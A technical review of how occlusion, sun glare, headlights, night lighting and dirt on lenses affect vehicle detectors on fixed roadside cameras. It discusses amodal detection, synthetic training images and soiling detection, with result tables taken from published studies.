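Two drones filmed the same traffic from 300 m up to provide the labels. At that height, a 4 m tall truck 100 m to one side of the drone hides only 1.4 m of road, so the labels include vehicles that the roadside cameras cannot see. About 18% of vehicles count as completely hidden in a single camera's view, compared with about 5% when all of a scene's cameras are used together. This difference is the main argument for combining cameras.

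To compare scenes, Zhu and colleagues calculated the share of each vehicle's outline that nearer vehicles covered in each camera's view. For each 30-second clip, they averaged this share over all vehicles and all the scene's cameras. From four of the scenes, they used the least occluded tenth of the clips (averages below 0.23) as an easy test set and the most occluded tenth (averages above 0.48) as a hard one. They trained the detectors on the remaining clips.

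The table shows results for detectors that combine images from all cameras into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a map of the road seen from above. The mAP here is calculated by matching predicted and labelled vehicles by the distance between their centres, from 0.5 to 4 m, instead of by IoU. The MIC-BEV scores come from *MIC-BEV* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025).

| Detector | Easy mAP | Hard mAP | Hard as a share of easy |
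|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | 0.513 | 0.284 | 55% |
| PETRv2 | 0.587 | 0.414 | 71% |
| BEVFormer | 0.609 | 0.433 | 71% |
| DETR3D | 0.644 | 0.471 | 73% |
| RoBEV | 0.684 | 0.524 | 77% |
| MIC-BEV | 0.743 | 0.562 | 76% |

Five of the six detectors lost between 23% and 29% of their score. MIC-BEV scores higher than RoBEV on both sets but loses about the same proportion of its score, so its improvement is not specific to occlusion. StreamPETR lost the most, even though it uses information about each object from earlier frames, which should help when a vehicle is briefly hidden. This may be because most of the detectors failed to estimate speed reliably on this dataset, and a wrong speed puts a hidden vehicle in the wrong place.

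The detectors located the vehicles they found almost equally well in both sets. BEVFormer's average position error rose only from 0.56 to 0.60 m, and RoBEV's stayed at 0.44 m. Most of the loss therefore came from missed vehicles and false detections. However, the average errors changed little partly because the scoring counts a prediction too far from the real vehicle as a miss and excludes it from the average.

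The gap between the two sets reflects more than occlusion because the clips show different traffic. Clips with more occlusion usually contain more vehicles, and Zhang and colleagues note that the hard set also has more distant vehicles and less overlap between camera views. The occlusion measure counts a vehicle outside a camera's view as completely hidden from that camera, so it mixes occlusion with limited camera overlap. Lighting could instead narrow the gap. The dataset's night clips show normal rather than heavy traffic, so they may be more common in the easy set and make it harder. Comparing the same vehicle with and without something in front of it would better isolate the effect of occlusion.

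### Predicting the whole object from its visible part

Amodal detection predicts the full extent of an object, including the parts the camera cannot see. A conventional, or modal, detector outlines only the visible part. An amodal box around a half-hidden car reaches down to the road, which removes the position error described above. But amodal boxes can make non-maximum suppression worse, because boxes around whole cars overlap more than boxes around their visible parts.

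The main difficulty is getting training labels. People who label a half-hidden car have to guess where its hidden edges are, and their guesses vary. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing the Invisible*, avoided most of this guesswork by pasting pedestrians, vehicles and other objects over photographs of fully visible cars. They trained one network to complete a car's outline and another to paint in the missing surface. On 100 real images, the completed outlines had an average IoU of 0.82 with the labelled ones. But the team placed the covering objects at random, so the composite images did not show how traffic actually hides a car.

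A fixed camera offers a way round this problem, because it sees many vehicles in the same place over time, some hidden and some in full view. Reddy, Tamburo and Narasimhan, in *WALT* (2022), used time-lapse video from 12 cameras over streets and other public places. Their method has four steps:

1. An existing model finds and outlines the vehicles and people in each frame.
2. The software keeps those that appear fully visible. On a flat road, a nearer vehicle hides the lower part of a farther one, so the software rejects an object if another box covers much of its bottom edge.
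3. It makes an empty background by taking the median colour of each pixel over many frames, separately for different times of day and weather.
4. It pastes the saved cut-outs onto the background in layers, so that some cover others. Each cut-out goes back to the spot where the camera saw it, which keeps its size and angle correct.

The complete outline of every pasted object is known, so the network can learn from the hidden parts without manual labelling. By contrast, general copy-paste augmentation puts objects in arbitrary places, and random erasing only blanks out parts of the image.

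In the second step, a stricter limit on overlap keeps out more of the partly hidden objects that would teach the network wrong outlines, but it collects objects more slowly. With short bursts of video every few minutes, accuracy levelled off after about 14 days of filming.

Reddy and colleagues first tested the network on pasted images. For half-hidden objects, they report improvements in detection accuracy of nearly 90% for people and 60% for vehicles over a conventional model. These figures overstate the method's advantage because the test images came from the same pasting process as the training images, and the scoring penalized the conventional model for outlining only the visible part of each object, as it had been trained to do.

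Their other test comes close to the clean comparison that RoScenes lacks. They looked for objects that stayed in one place, such as parked cars, and took the outline from a moment when nothing was in the way. They then checked the network's prediction for the same object when something else covered it. This gave 536 real objects in about 60,000 frames. The table shows the average IoU, in per cent, for objects whose boxes were more than half covered by other boxes:

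| Network | Trained on human labels | Trained on pasted images |
|---|---|---|
| ASN | 76.9 | 81.9 |
| BCNet | 77.4 | 88.3 |
| WALT's own network | 78.2 | 91.7 |

All three networks improved, so the benefit is not limited to one design, though its size varies by design. WALT's own network predicts the target, the object covering it and anything behind it. The test is limited because its reference outlines come from a model and may share that model's mistakes, and because parked cars have no motion blur.

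*WALT3D* (Vuong, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) corrected a flaw in the pasting step. The earlier method worked only with flat images, so it could paste two cars where they would have to occupy the same space. *WALT3D* estimates the camera's position with the help of Google Street View and fits a 3D shape to every vehicle and person. It then selects only objects that do not intersect and pastes them from farthest to nearest.

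The more realistic images made training more efficient. A quarter of the WALT3D images gave about the same accuracy as 60% of the older ones, which matters for an agency that wants to adapt a model to many cameras. With all the images, the advantage over the older method was small. Vuong and colleagues also tested the detectors on two datasets with hand-drawn amodal labels. KINS shows streets from a moving car, and COCO-Amodal contains everyday photographs. The scores are AP for boxes:

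| Training data | KINS | COCO-Amodal |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (visible parts only) | 27.8 | 38.0 |
| COCO and WALT | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| COCO and WALT3D | 28.8 | 43.2 |
| COCO and human amodal labels | 36.8 | 46.9 |
| COCO, human amodal labels and WALT3D | 38.8 | 48.7 |

On the driving images, WALT3D alone added one point, while human labels, which included KINS's own training images, added nine. The pasted images were therefore not a substitute for labels from the type of scene where the detector would be used, but combining them with those labels added another two points. The gain might be larger on roadside images, because the pasted images come from fixed cameras, but results on these two datasets cannot confirm that.

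Better bounding boxes also improved tracking. With the same simple tracker on pedestrian videos, the WALT3D detector raised IDF1, a measure of how consistently each person keeps one identity, from 46.7 to 49.5, though many identity errors remained.

Estimates of a car's orientation still became much worse as more of the car was hidden. On photographs with three levels of occlusion, the WALT3D model was within 30 degrees of the correct pose for 70.4% of cars at the lightest level and 35.3% at the heaviest. The method is also weak on rare vehicles, because it needs a standard 3D shape to start from. Cut-outs from different times of day can also have mismatched lighting.

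The overlap rule compares each vehicle only with other detected objects, so it can select vehicles partly hidden by fixed objects such as trees and poles as fully visible. If a sign always hides the same corner of a lane, the software may save incomplete cars from that spot as complete ones. Vuong and colleagues trained a separate classifier to catch such cases. It was more accurate than the overlap rule but changed the final results by less than half a point of AP, because their data contained few such errors. These errors could be much more common in footage from a camera whose view is partly blocked by a sign.

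Newer work uses large pretrained models. *Segment Anything, Even Occluded* (2025) and *Stable Diffusion-Based Approach for Human De-Occlusion* (2025) both cite WALT, and the second applies an image generator to partly hidden people. A generator can produce a convincing picture of the missing part, but that picture is a guess based on other people or vehicles.

### Objects that are almost completely hidden

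Amodal training helps much less when hardly anything is visible. *TAO-Amodal* (Hsieh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added boxes around whole objects to 2,907 general videos with 833 object categories. The videos include driving scenes but are not a roadside dataset. Visibility is the IoU between the box around the visible part and the box around the whole object. An object counts as heavily occluded if its visibility is below 10%, and as partly occluded if it is between 10% and 80%.

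They started with an existing tracker, GTR, and added a small module that learns to enlarge its boxes to cover the whole object. They trained only this module, with the help of pasted objects, and left the rest of the tracker unchanged. The table gives the AP for detection before and after:

| Objects | Heavily occluded | Partly occluded | Mostly visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories, before | 0.78 | 13.24 | 37.54 |
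| All categories, after | 0.80 | 16.41 | 37.74 |
| People only, before | 0.29 | 37.15 | 71.49 |
| People only, after | 1.94 | 69.87 | 83.86 |

The module made almost no difference for heavily occluded objects in general. It produced a large gain for partly hidden people because people are the most common category in the videos and have similar proportions, so a head and shoulders indicate roughly where the feet should be. The original tracker often found these people but drew boxes too small to count as correct. A system that only needs to count pedestrians would therefore benefit less than the scores suggest.

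More training does not easily solve the problem. When Hsieh and colleagues retrained the whole tracker instead of the small module, its AP for partly occluded objects fell from 13.24 to 10.36. They suggest that 500 training videos were too few to overcome the model's learned tendency to outline only the visible parts. But quadrupling the module's training data raised its gain on partly occluded objects only from 3.3 to 3.7 points.

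Earlier frames helped more with heavy occlusion. Hsieh and colleagues added a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position from its past movement, and used depth estimates to discard implausible predictions. This raised the AP for heavily occluded objects from 0.8 to 2.0, which is still very low, and slightly reduced it for other objects. The method also works only for objects detected in earlier frames. TAO-Amodal labels hidden objects only if they were visible earlier in the video, so its scores leave out cases such as a car that enters the camera's view already hidden behind a truck.

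## Glare, headlights and uneven light

Bright sun or headlights can hide a car from a camera even when nothing blocks the view. Strong light can saturate pixels, spread across the image as stray light, form false shapes inside the lens, and cause the automatic exposure to darken the rest of the scene. Saturation completely destroys information. The other effects mostly change how the scene looks, but each can also erase faint detail.

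### Four effects of strong light

Saturation can hide a whole vehicle. If a white van and the sunlit road beside it are both brighter than the camera can record, they appear as a single white area with no edge between them. Only a shorter exposure or a frame taken in different light can show the edge.

Stray light causes veiling glare. Some of the light that enters a lens reflects between its glass surfaces or off the inside of the barrel and lands all over the sensor, like a thin haze. Dirt on the glass scatters light in a similar way. If the stray light adds the same amount G everywhere, the contrast C between a bright area and a dark one is

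C = (Lmax − Lmin) / (Lmax + Lmin + 2G)

Stray light lowers the contrast between two areas, such as a car and the road behind it. Contrast here is the difference between their light levels divided by the sum, so levels of 100 and 20 give 80/120, or 0.67. Adding 200 units of stray light to both areas raises the levels to 300 and 220, and the contrast falls to 80/520, or 0.15. A shorter exposure does not restore the contrast, because it multiplies every level by the same factor, which cancels out.

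Stray light leaves the difference of 80 unchanged, so software that knew G could subtract the haze before detection. But stray light also adds noise, because light arrives as photons and the random variation in their number grows with the square root of the total. If each unit of light is 10 photons, the car differs from the road by 800 photons. The random variation is about 32 photons without stray light and 55 with it, so the car remains easy to see. A dark car at level 22 on a road at level 20 differs by only 20 photons, while stray light raises the variation from 15 to 47. A detector can still pick out a large dark shape by combining many pixels, but it loses fine detail.

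Reflections between the lens surfaces can also form distinct spots, rings and streaks, known as flare. Esfahani and Wang (2021), in *Robust Glare Detection*, note circular artefacts and sharp edges in images with flare. A detector may mistake a bright spot for a lamp. A saturated spot hides whatever is behind it, while a faint one leaves that detail in the image.

When automatic exposure compensates for a bright light, it darkens the whole image, including areas the light doesn't reach. Suppose a dark car has a pixel value of 24 and the road beside it 40. If a low sun makes the camera cut its exposure to an eighth, the values become 3 and 5. Software can brighten the image again, but the difference between the car and the road has shrunk from 16 steps to 2, and noise may be just as large. Halving the exposure would leave 12 and 20, which a detector trained on images of varied brightness should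 handle.

Even finding glare in an image is difficult. Esfahani and Wang looked for bright areas with weak colour and low local contrast. They measured contrast as the spread of brightness in a small window divided by the average brightness there. Stray light raises the average and so lowers the contrast. They warn that glare looks different depending on the camera's shutter speed and exposure. Their best network, trained on part of a set of 200 labelled images from the internet, reached an F1 score of only 0.49, and more than half of the pixels it marked as glare were not glare.

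### Low sun along the road

On roads that run east to west, some cameras face the rising or setting sun. A camera tilted 15 degrees downwards with a vertical field of view of 40 degrees captures up to 5 degrees above the horizon. Near the equator, the sun crosses those 5 degrees in about 20 minutes, and it takes longer at higher latitudes. Stray light can last longer, because the sun can strike the front glass even when it is outside the picture.

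Daily averages can hide such a short failure. If a counter finds 97% of vehicles for eleven and a half hours and 50% for the remaining half hour, it averages 95% if traffic is steady. Results by hour or light condition are therefore more useful.

Thanajiranthorn, Vongpramate and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing sustainable development with an intelligent vehicle detection system*, published such results for existing cameras at the gates of a Thai university. The cameras stood 4 to 6 m high and pointed 30 to 45 degrees downwards. A small YOLOv8 model, without any training on local images, fed a tracker that counted vehicles crossing a line. Two people labelled 1,135 crossings in 240 minutes of video:

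| Condition | Crossings | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good daylight, light traffic | 185 | 96.8% | 96.2% |
| Morning peak | 428 | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| Evening peak, back-lit | 312 | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| Rain | 143 | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| Night | 67 | 86.6% | 86.6% |

The morning peak is the fairest comparison for the back-lit evening because traffic was dense in both. Recall differed by 1.9 points between the two, about the same as the standard error of the difference, so chance could explain the gap. The steep camera tilt probably also kept the sun out of the picture, so the result is weak evidence of how a camera pointed straight at the sun would perform.

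*Real-Time Urban Traffic Monitoring System Based on Edge Computing* (2026) reports that a halo of sunlight on the lens of a camera 9 m above a street in Ayacucho, Peru, temporarily stopped detection. The halo cleared within two or three seconds, and the tracker then recovered the vehicles. A car at 30 km/h travels 17 to 25 m in that time. The system keeps a lost track for 90 frames, or 4 to 4.5 seconds at its processing speed, so a halo that lasted longer would make it treat the same cars as new ones.

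### GLARE, a test with real sunlight

An older dataset shows how much training on real glare might help, although its images come from moving cars. For *GLARE* (2022), Gray, Moraes and colleagues searched about 40 hours of dashcam footage from the Orlando area for traffic signs filmed in strong sun glare. They kept 2,157 images from 33 videos. They then trained seven detectors on LISA, an established set of American traffic signs without strong glare, on GLARE, or on both, and tested them on GLARE images. The table gives the mAP@50:95 of selected detectors and the published averages for all seven:

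| Detector | Trained on LISA | Trained on GLARE | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 10.0 | 34.6 | 41.1 |
| YOLOv8 | 15.0 | 41.0 | 43.9 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 19.7 | 35.8 | 44.1 |
| TOOD | 31.2 | 42.6 | 49.8 |
| Average of all seven | 19.4 | 39.6 | 42.3 |

The average for training on both sets appears to be miscalculated, because the seven individual scores average 45.3. Either figure is more than twice the 19.4 for detectors trained without glare, so the images still contained a good deal of information that those detectors did not use.

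The scores do not show how much glare itself reduces accuracy. Gray and colleagues did not test the detectors on matching images without glare, so part of the low score may come from unfamiliar cameras and roads. They also tested the LISA-trained detectors on a smaller set containing only the sign types found in both datasets. About half of the sign types in GLARE appear in only one video, so some test frames come from the same videos as the training frames, which makes the test easier for detectors trained on GLARE.

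GLARE supports collecting training images for fixed cameras when the sun is low, but its scores do not predict how much glare would hurt a roadside model or how much those images would help. It covers traffic signs, which are small and have standard designs, whereas vehicles are larger and vary more. Glare on a dashcam also changes whenever the car turns, while a fixed camera gets similar glare at the same hour on successive days. A modest number of images from that hour might therefore improve a model at its own site more than many dashcam images would, but this cannot be tested with GLARE.

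Darkness alone may matter less for signs. *Traffic Sign Detection and Quality Assessment Using YOLOv8* (2025) found mean detection rates of 0.82 by day and 0.83 at night. These rates describe the model's peak performance, so they can obscure the effect of momentary glare. Signs also reflect headlights back towards the car, which helps a dashcam but not a roadside camera looking at a dark vehicle.

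### Headlights at night

At night, a car's headlights can saturate in the image while its body stays almost black, so the detector loses the car's outline. Its bounding box may also include the lit patch of road in front of an oncoming car. If that moves the bottom edge of the box 3 m closer to the camera on the road, a system that locates cars by this edge places the car 3 m too close.

Elshebli, Erdos and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Weather, Lighting, and Camera Viewpoint*, nevertheless found that counts were more accurate at night. They fixed a phone to a footbridge over a two-lane highway in Győr, Hungary, and recorded one hour in each condition from each of three positions. They used the same YOLOv8 model, tracker and settings throughout, and checked the counts by hand.

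In Ayacucho, the researchers reviewed 200 vehicles by day and 200 at night. *Comparative Evaluation of Deep Learning Object Detectors for Real-Time Parking Occupancy Detection* (2026) used a fixed camera over a university car park and classified each space as free, occupied or unavailable. Its field test had two daytime sessions and one at night, each lasting 31 minutes. The results from all four sites disagree on whether night is harder:

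| Site | Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Győr, clear weather | F1 of the count | 97.7–98.2% | 98.8–99.7% |
| Ayacucho | Vehicles detected | 97.0% | 92.5% |
| Thai university gates | F1 of the count | 96.2% in good light | 86.6% |
| University car park | Spaces classified correctly | 87.5% | 91.8% |

Traffic explains at least part of the disagreement. Elshebli and colleagues filmed the daytime scenes in the morning rush hour and the night scenes between 19:00 and 20:00, when far fewer vehicles hid one another. They say their data cannot separate the effect of occlusion from the effect of light. The road also had steady street lighting, and the high viewpoint reduced headlight glare. They locked the phone's exposure too, so automatic exposure could not darken the image.

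The Ayacucho camera missed 6 of the 200 vehicles by day and 15 at night. A score of 0.6 or more in a single frame was enough for a vehicle to count as detected. The study attributes the extra misses at night mainly to dark vehicles whose outlines faded into the background. It also reports that yellow sodium street lamps shifted the colours and affected confidence for some vehicle types. Tracks also broke sooner at night, after an average of 74 frames instead of 87. The 95% confidence intervals for the two detection rates overlap slightly, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

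The Thai night result is even less certain. The system found 58 of 67 vehicles, which is compatible with a true recall from about 76% to 93%. In the car park, the intervals for day and night also overlap. The model missed more cars by day, when shadows and overexposure interfered. The researchers had removed badly overexposed images from the training and test data, which may have left the model poorly prepared for strong sunlight.

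*Citywide traffic sensor network in Nova Gorica, Slovenia* (2026) quotes an accuracy of 90% to 95% for roadside cameras that count motor vehicles, but only in daytime. An agency that needs counts around the clock would have to test such a device separately after dark.

*PaniCar* (2025), a study of driver-assistance systems, tested the effect of emergency lights in a controlled experiment that removed the influence of traffic. The researchers placed a phone camera five metres from a grey car with emergency lights on its roof, filmed it at different levels of ambient light with the emergency lights on and off, and ran four pretrained detectors on the videos. The detectors' confidence stayed high when there was enough ambient light or the emergency lights were off, but became unstable when the surroundings were dark and the lights were flashing.

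A roadside camera is usually much farther away, so the size of the effect may differ. If the flashes make the detector's confidence in a car swing between 0.3 and 0.8, and the cut-off is 0.5, the detector will miss the car whenever its confidence falls below the cut-off. In video, a tracker can fill in these short gaps, but a system that receives one snapshot every few seconds, like the one in New York, may miss the car completely.

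### Wet roads and moving shadows

A wet road reflects headlights as long streaks. In Győr, these reflections and headlight glare occasionally caused false detections near the lower edge of the monitored area. Heavy rain sometimes caused false detections too, by leaving streaks in the image. Dark grey and black vehicles were more likely to go undetected for a few frames.

These errors barely affected the final counts at night. The F1 score was 99.5% to 99.7% on rainy nights, and the difference from clear nights was not statistically significant at any of the three positions. The counter counted a vehicle only after several matching detections and a line crossing, which filters out brief reflections. A reflection that moves with a car could pass both tests. Busier roads would also have more reflections and less empty road between them.

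By day, a low sun lengthens shadows. When the sun is 15 degrees above the horizon, a truck 4 m high casts a shadow about 15 m long (4 / tan 15°), enough to cross four lanes. Shadows move with their vehicles, so a simple counter that detects movement can count two vehicles as one if their shadows touch. A learned detector is less likely to make this mistake, but it may still miss a dark car inside the shadow, especially if the camera is exposing for the sunlit road.

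Headlights also cast moving shadows, which in Ayacucho swept across the fronts of nearby buildings and sometimes produced false detections. The tracker removed those that were too brief. Even after this filtering, false detections of all kinds rose from 2.1 an hour by day to 4.3 at night.

### Tunnel mouths and tunnel lighting

At a tunnel mouth, one frame can contain both daylight and lamplight. Suppose the road outside is 100 times as bright as the road inside, and the camera records the outside road at a pixel value of 200. The road inside is then recorded at 2, and a car twice as bright as that road at 4. An exposure long enough to show the car clearly would saturate everything outside.

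*A lightweight tunnel vehicle re-Identification model based on YOLOv11n and FaceNet* (2025), which used cameras at the entrance and exit of the Pingyanshan Tunnel in China, describes steady lighting inside the tunnel and uneven light where it meets the open air. However, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *An Adaptive Vehicle Detection Model for Traffic Surveillance of Highway Tunnels* that passing headlights change the brightness of tunnel images from one frame to the next.

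Their system calculates the average brightness of each frame and sends unusually dark or bright frames to a neural network that makes them look normally lit. YOLOv7 then looks for vehicles. For the comparison, the team trained each detector once on the original images and once on the adjusted ones. The dataset contained 2,600 images, 800 of them too bright and 800 too dark. The results show scores before and after the adjustment:

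| Detector | Precision | Recall | mAP@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | 0.790 → 0.953 | 0.611 → 0.628 | 0.640 → 0.738 |
| Fast R-CNN | 0.632 → 0.676 | 0.602 → 0.628 | 0.625 → 0.653 |
| SSD | 0.618 → 0.629 | 0.582 → 0.594 | 0.593 → 0.609 |

YOLOv7 improved mostly by producing fewer false boxes. The share of its boxes that were wrong fell from 21% to 5%, but the share of vehicles it missed fell only from 39% to 37%. This would be expected if the adjustment made the images more like those the model was trained on without recovering lost information. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore vehicles hidden by strong light well.

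The gain for YOLOv7 is also much larger than for the other two detectors, so it may not carry over to a newer model. The team appears to have added rotated and shifted copies of the images before splitting them into training and test sets. Near-copies of the same frame could therefore have ended up in both sets and raised the scores.

Average brightness is also a crude test for glare. If headlights saturate a fifth of a frame at 255 and the rest is at 60, the average is 99, which could easily pass as normal. The system would leave the frame unadjusted, although a fifth of it is blank.

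### Turning daytime images into night images

A network of the same kind can also turn labelled daytime images into artificial night images for training. The vehicles should stay in place, so the existing bounding boxes remain valid and nobody has to label dark footage. Unlike a filter that darkens every pixel, the network can add the lit headlights, street lamps and reflections that a convincing night scene needs.

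CycleGAN, which Wei and colleagues adapted, can be trained without day and night photographs of the same scene. One network, G, turns a day image x into a night image, and another, F, turns night into day. Two more networks are trained to distinguish the generated images from real ones, which pushes G and F towards realistic results. Training also penalizes the difference between F(G(x)) and x, because an image translated to night and back should match the original.

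This penalty does not guarantee that every vehicle will be preserved. G could hide a car in a way that F can reverse, so the round trip looks correct even though the night image is wrong. The networks that score realism can also give higher scores to images with added cars if cars are common in the real images. In Wei and colleagues' tunnel images, the original CycleGAN added vehicles that did not exist.

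Such errors make the copied labels wrong. If the translation erases a car but its box remains, the detector learns to report a vehicle on an empty road. An added car has no box, so the detector learns to treat a realistic vehicle as background.

Wei and colleagues reduced the problem by adding an edge loss, which penalizes differences between the outlines in the original and translated images. It lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, from 30.2 to 28.0 for overexposed images and from 199.3 to 192.3 for dark images. By this measure, the translated dark images were still much less realistic than the translated bright ones. However, if glare has erased a car's outline from the original, the edge loss penalizes the network for drawing the car back in, even if the redrawn outline is correct.

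Wei and colleagues describe IA-GAN, which turns each labelled daytime image into several night images with different levels of light. They report that such translation methods have improved vehicle detection, but warn that they can be unstable and depart from real traffic conditions. Their own figures are for making badly lit images look normal, so they do not measure the benefit of training on artificial night images.

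Only real night images can show whether the training has worked. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's drone tests, training on artificially darkened images failed that test. Translated images may do better because they can include light sources, but they need to be tested the same way. The Ayacucho team has about 1,300 unlabelled night images from its own site. It could label some of them as a test set and use the rest for training, since they show the same street lamps and dark cars that the camera records every night.

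## Dirt and water on the lens

A speck of dust on a camera's front glass usually dims a wide patch of the image slightly and scatters stray light into it. The speck doesn't appear as a sharp black spot because the camera is focused on a road tens of metres away. Mud, water and ice can do much more harm. Dust, mud, water and ice on the lens are all called soiling. Nearly all measurements of how soiling affects vision models come from cameras on vehicles, and many use clean images with dirt added by software.

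### How dirt changes the image

Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, describe both effects with one equation:

observed(x) = a(x) · clean(x) + c · b(x)

Here x is a position in the image, and a(x) is the share of the scene's light that gets past the dirt, from 0 to 1. b(x) is how strongly the dirt scatters light into that position, and c is the total light falling on the front glass, including light from outside the picture. The team tested the equation by projecting checkerboards onto a scene and photographing it through a dirty lens. The black squares gave off no light, so any brightness there came from scattering. Adding the measured dimming and scattering predicted the fully lit image with an average error of 0.6%.

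Thin dirt does little harm because the first term multiplies the scene's brightness by a(x). If a(x) is 0.9 across a car, its edges and windows keep 90% of their differences in brightness. Where a(x) is 0, the camera records nothing of the scene.

NASA Tech Briefs' *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (2008) gives a way to calculate a(x). Light from a distant point passes through the front glass in a bundle about as wide as the lens's aperture, the opening that lets light in. An opaque speck on the glass dims a pixel by the fraction of the bundle it blocks. A speck 1 mm wide in front of a 5 mm aperture blocks at most (1/5)², or 4%, of the light, so a pixel value of 200 falls no lower than 192.

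However, the dimmed patch is large. If the glass is 30 mm in front of the aperture, the speck affects an angle of about (5 + 1)/30 = 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees, which is almost a fifth of the width of a 60-degree view.

The width of the aperture equals the focal length divided by the f-number. Short, wide-angle lenses therefore have small apertures, and many cameras also narrow the aperture in bright light. Both changes make the same speck darker and its edges sharper:

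| Focal length | f-number | Aperture | Most light a 1 mm speck can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | f/2 | 5 mm | 4% |
| 4 mm | f/2 | 2 mm | 25% |
| 10 mm | f/8 | 1.25 mm | 64% |
| 2 mm | f/2 | 1 mm | 100% |

A wide aperture has the opposite effect. Shi, Bahat and colleagues note in *Seeing through obstructions with diffractive cloaking* that an array of cameras can act as one very large aperture and blur nearby obstructions until they barely show.

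Patches wider than the aperture block part of the image completely. With the 5 mm aperture and the glass 30 mm away, a 10 mm splash of mud blocks all the light over an angle of about (10 − 5)/30 radians, or 9.5 degrees. At a distance of 40 m, that hides a strip of road 6.7 m wide, nearly two lanes. The mud also dims a wider band around the strip.

The equation fits water drops less well because a drop bends light like a small extra lens, smearing and displacing detail instead of dimming it. How much a drop affects a model depends on the task. In one image from *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019), a network still detected a bus behind a large drop but mislabelled much of the road there.

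Headlights and a low sun increase the light that a dirty window scatters into the camera. Suppose a car has a brightness of 30 and the road beside it 60, and the window transmits 80% of that light (a = 0.8) and adds 5% of the surrounding light (b = 0.05). In even light, with the surrounding light c at 200, the camera records 34 for the car and 58 for the road. If headlights raise c to 2,000, it records 124 and 148. The contrast between car and road is 0.33 through clean glass, 0.26 through dirty glass in even light, and 0.09 through dirty glass with headlights. A model that detects cars through a dirty window at noon can therefore miss them at dusk. These figures are a rough guide, because Gu and colleagues' simplified equation becomes inaccurate when much more light comes from some directions than from others.

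### The WoodScape soiling images

*WoodScape* (Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first public dataset of soiled camera images. The images came from four fisheye cameras on the outside of a car, each with a 190-degree view. Real soiling is rare, so the researchers applied dirt to the lenses, sent drivers out for a while and repeated the process. The public set has 5,000 images with hand-drawn outlines around the dirt.

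*SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) defines the two original label classes by what a viewer can see. Soiling is opaque if nobody could tell what is behind it, and transparent if it blurs or distorts the scene but lets its colours through. Mud is usually opaque and water usually transparent, but water often produced opaque areas too. Later labels added a semi-transparent class between the two.

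Soiling of some kind covers about 61% of all pixels in WoodScape's public images, and opaque soiling alone covers 30%. A regularly cleaned roadside camera should rarely be this dirty, so the dataset is better suited to studying severe soiling than the thin film that builds up between cleanings.

### Detecting dirt by the area it covers

A soiling detector locates dirt so that the car can wash its camera or give less weight to detections from the dirty area. SoilingNet divided each image into tiles of 64 × 64 pixels and classified them with a small network. On each of the four cameras, it found about 99% of the soiled tiles, but only 59% to 71% of the tiles it flagged were soiled. Motion blur caused some of the false alarms because it looks much like transparent soiling. A false alarm that triggers a wash wastes water from a small tank.

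Giving each tile one label also hides information. If a tile is 47% clean, 35% covered in mud and 18% covered in water, its largest class is "clean", although dirt covers more than half of it. Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020), in *TiledSoilingNet*, therefore trained a network to estimate the share of each class in every tile. Training minimised this error:

error = √[(1/N) Σ_i Σ_j (t_ij − p_ij)²]

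Here t_ij is the true share of class j in tile i, p_ij is the predicted share, and N is the number of tiles. With 16 tiles per image, the typical error for each class was about 0.10, or ten percentage points. This part of the network ran about ten times faster than one that labels every pixel.

The team also tested how well a network could choose a single class for each tile:

| True class | Correct | Most common mistake |
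|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91% | Transparent (4%) |
| Transparent | 58% | Semi-transparent (24%) |
| Semi-transparent | 70% | Opaque (17%) |
| Opaque | 89% | Semi-transparent (9%) |

In the underlying counts, the network classified fewer than 1% of soiled tiles as clean. It was good at detecting dirt but much worse at estimating how much the dirt obscured. It also often misclassified clouds and sun glare as opaque soiling.

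The area of dirt on a lens is a poor guide to its severity. *A Static-to-Temporal Framework for Interpretable Camera Lens Soiling Severity Estimation* (2026) tested several severity scores on 522 clips, totalling 50,458 frames, from hundreds of working trucks. People had sorted the frames into five levels of severity, and the paper compared each score's ranking of the clips with the human ranking. A score based only on soiled area had a correlation of 0.32. Giving opaque dirt more weight than transparent dirt raised it to 0.70. The best version reached 0.79 by also giving more weight to dirt near the centre of the image and to badly soiled tiles.

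An agency that counts cars at a stop line could give the most weight to the tiles that show the line, because the centre is not always the most important part of a roadside image.

### Painting artificial dirt

Real soiled images cannot show how much accuracy the dirt costs, because no clean copy of the same moment exists, and they are hard to label. In *Let's Get Dirty*, Uřičář and colleagues got round both problems by painting dirt into clean images that already had labels. Their basic method has four steps:

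1. CycleGAN, the image-translation network described in the section on glare, turns a clean image into a soiled one at a quarter of the original width and height.
2. A second network, trained on WoodScape's outlines, marks the dirt in the result. The software blurs the edges of this mask, because real dirt has soft edges.
3. A third network enlarges the soiled image to full size.
4. The software combines the two images as (1 − m) · clean + m · soiled, where m is the mask's value at each pixel, from 0 for no dirt to 1 for opaque dirt.

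The fourth step is needed because CycleGAN alters the whole picture, whereas the combined image differs from the original only where there is dirt. The mask also provides a label for training soiling detectors without manual annotation. The method does not suit water, which distorts the background instead of covering it.

A refined version, DirtyGAN, can generate new dirt patterns. It compresses real dirt outlines into short lists of numbers, mixes two similar lists, and expands the mixture into a new outline. It then paints dirt only inside that outline.

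Uřičář and colleagues used the basic method to measure the effect of dirt on segmentation, the labelling of every pixel. They trained the network DeepLabV3+ on either clean or soiled images and tested it on both. The scores are the mean IoU over all classes, in per cent:

| Dataset | Training images | Tested on clean | Tested on soiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoodScape | Clean | 56.6 | 34.8 |
| WoodScape | Soiled | 52.1 | 48.2 |
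| Cityscapes | Clean | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| Cityscapes | Soiled | 35.5 | 38.0 |

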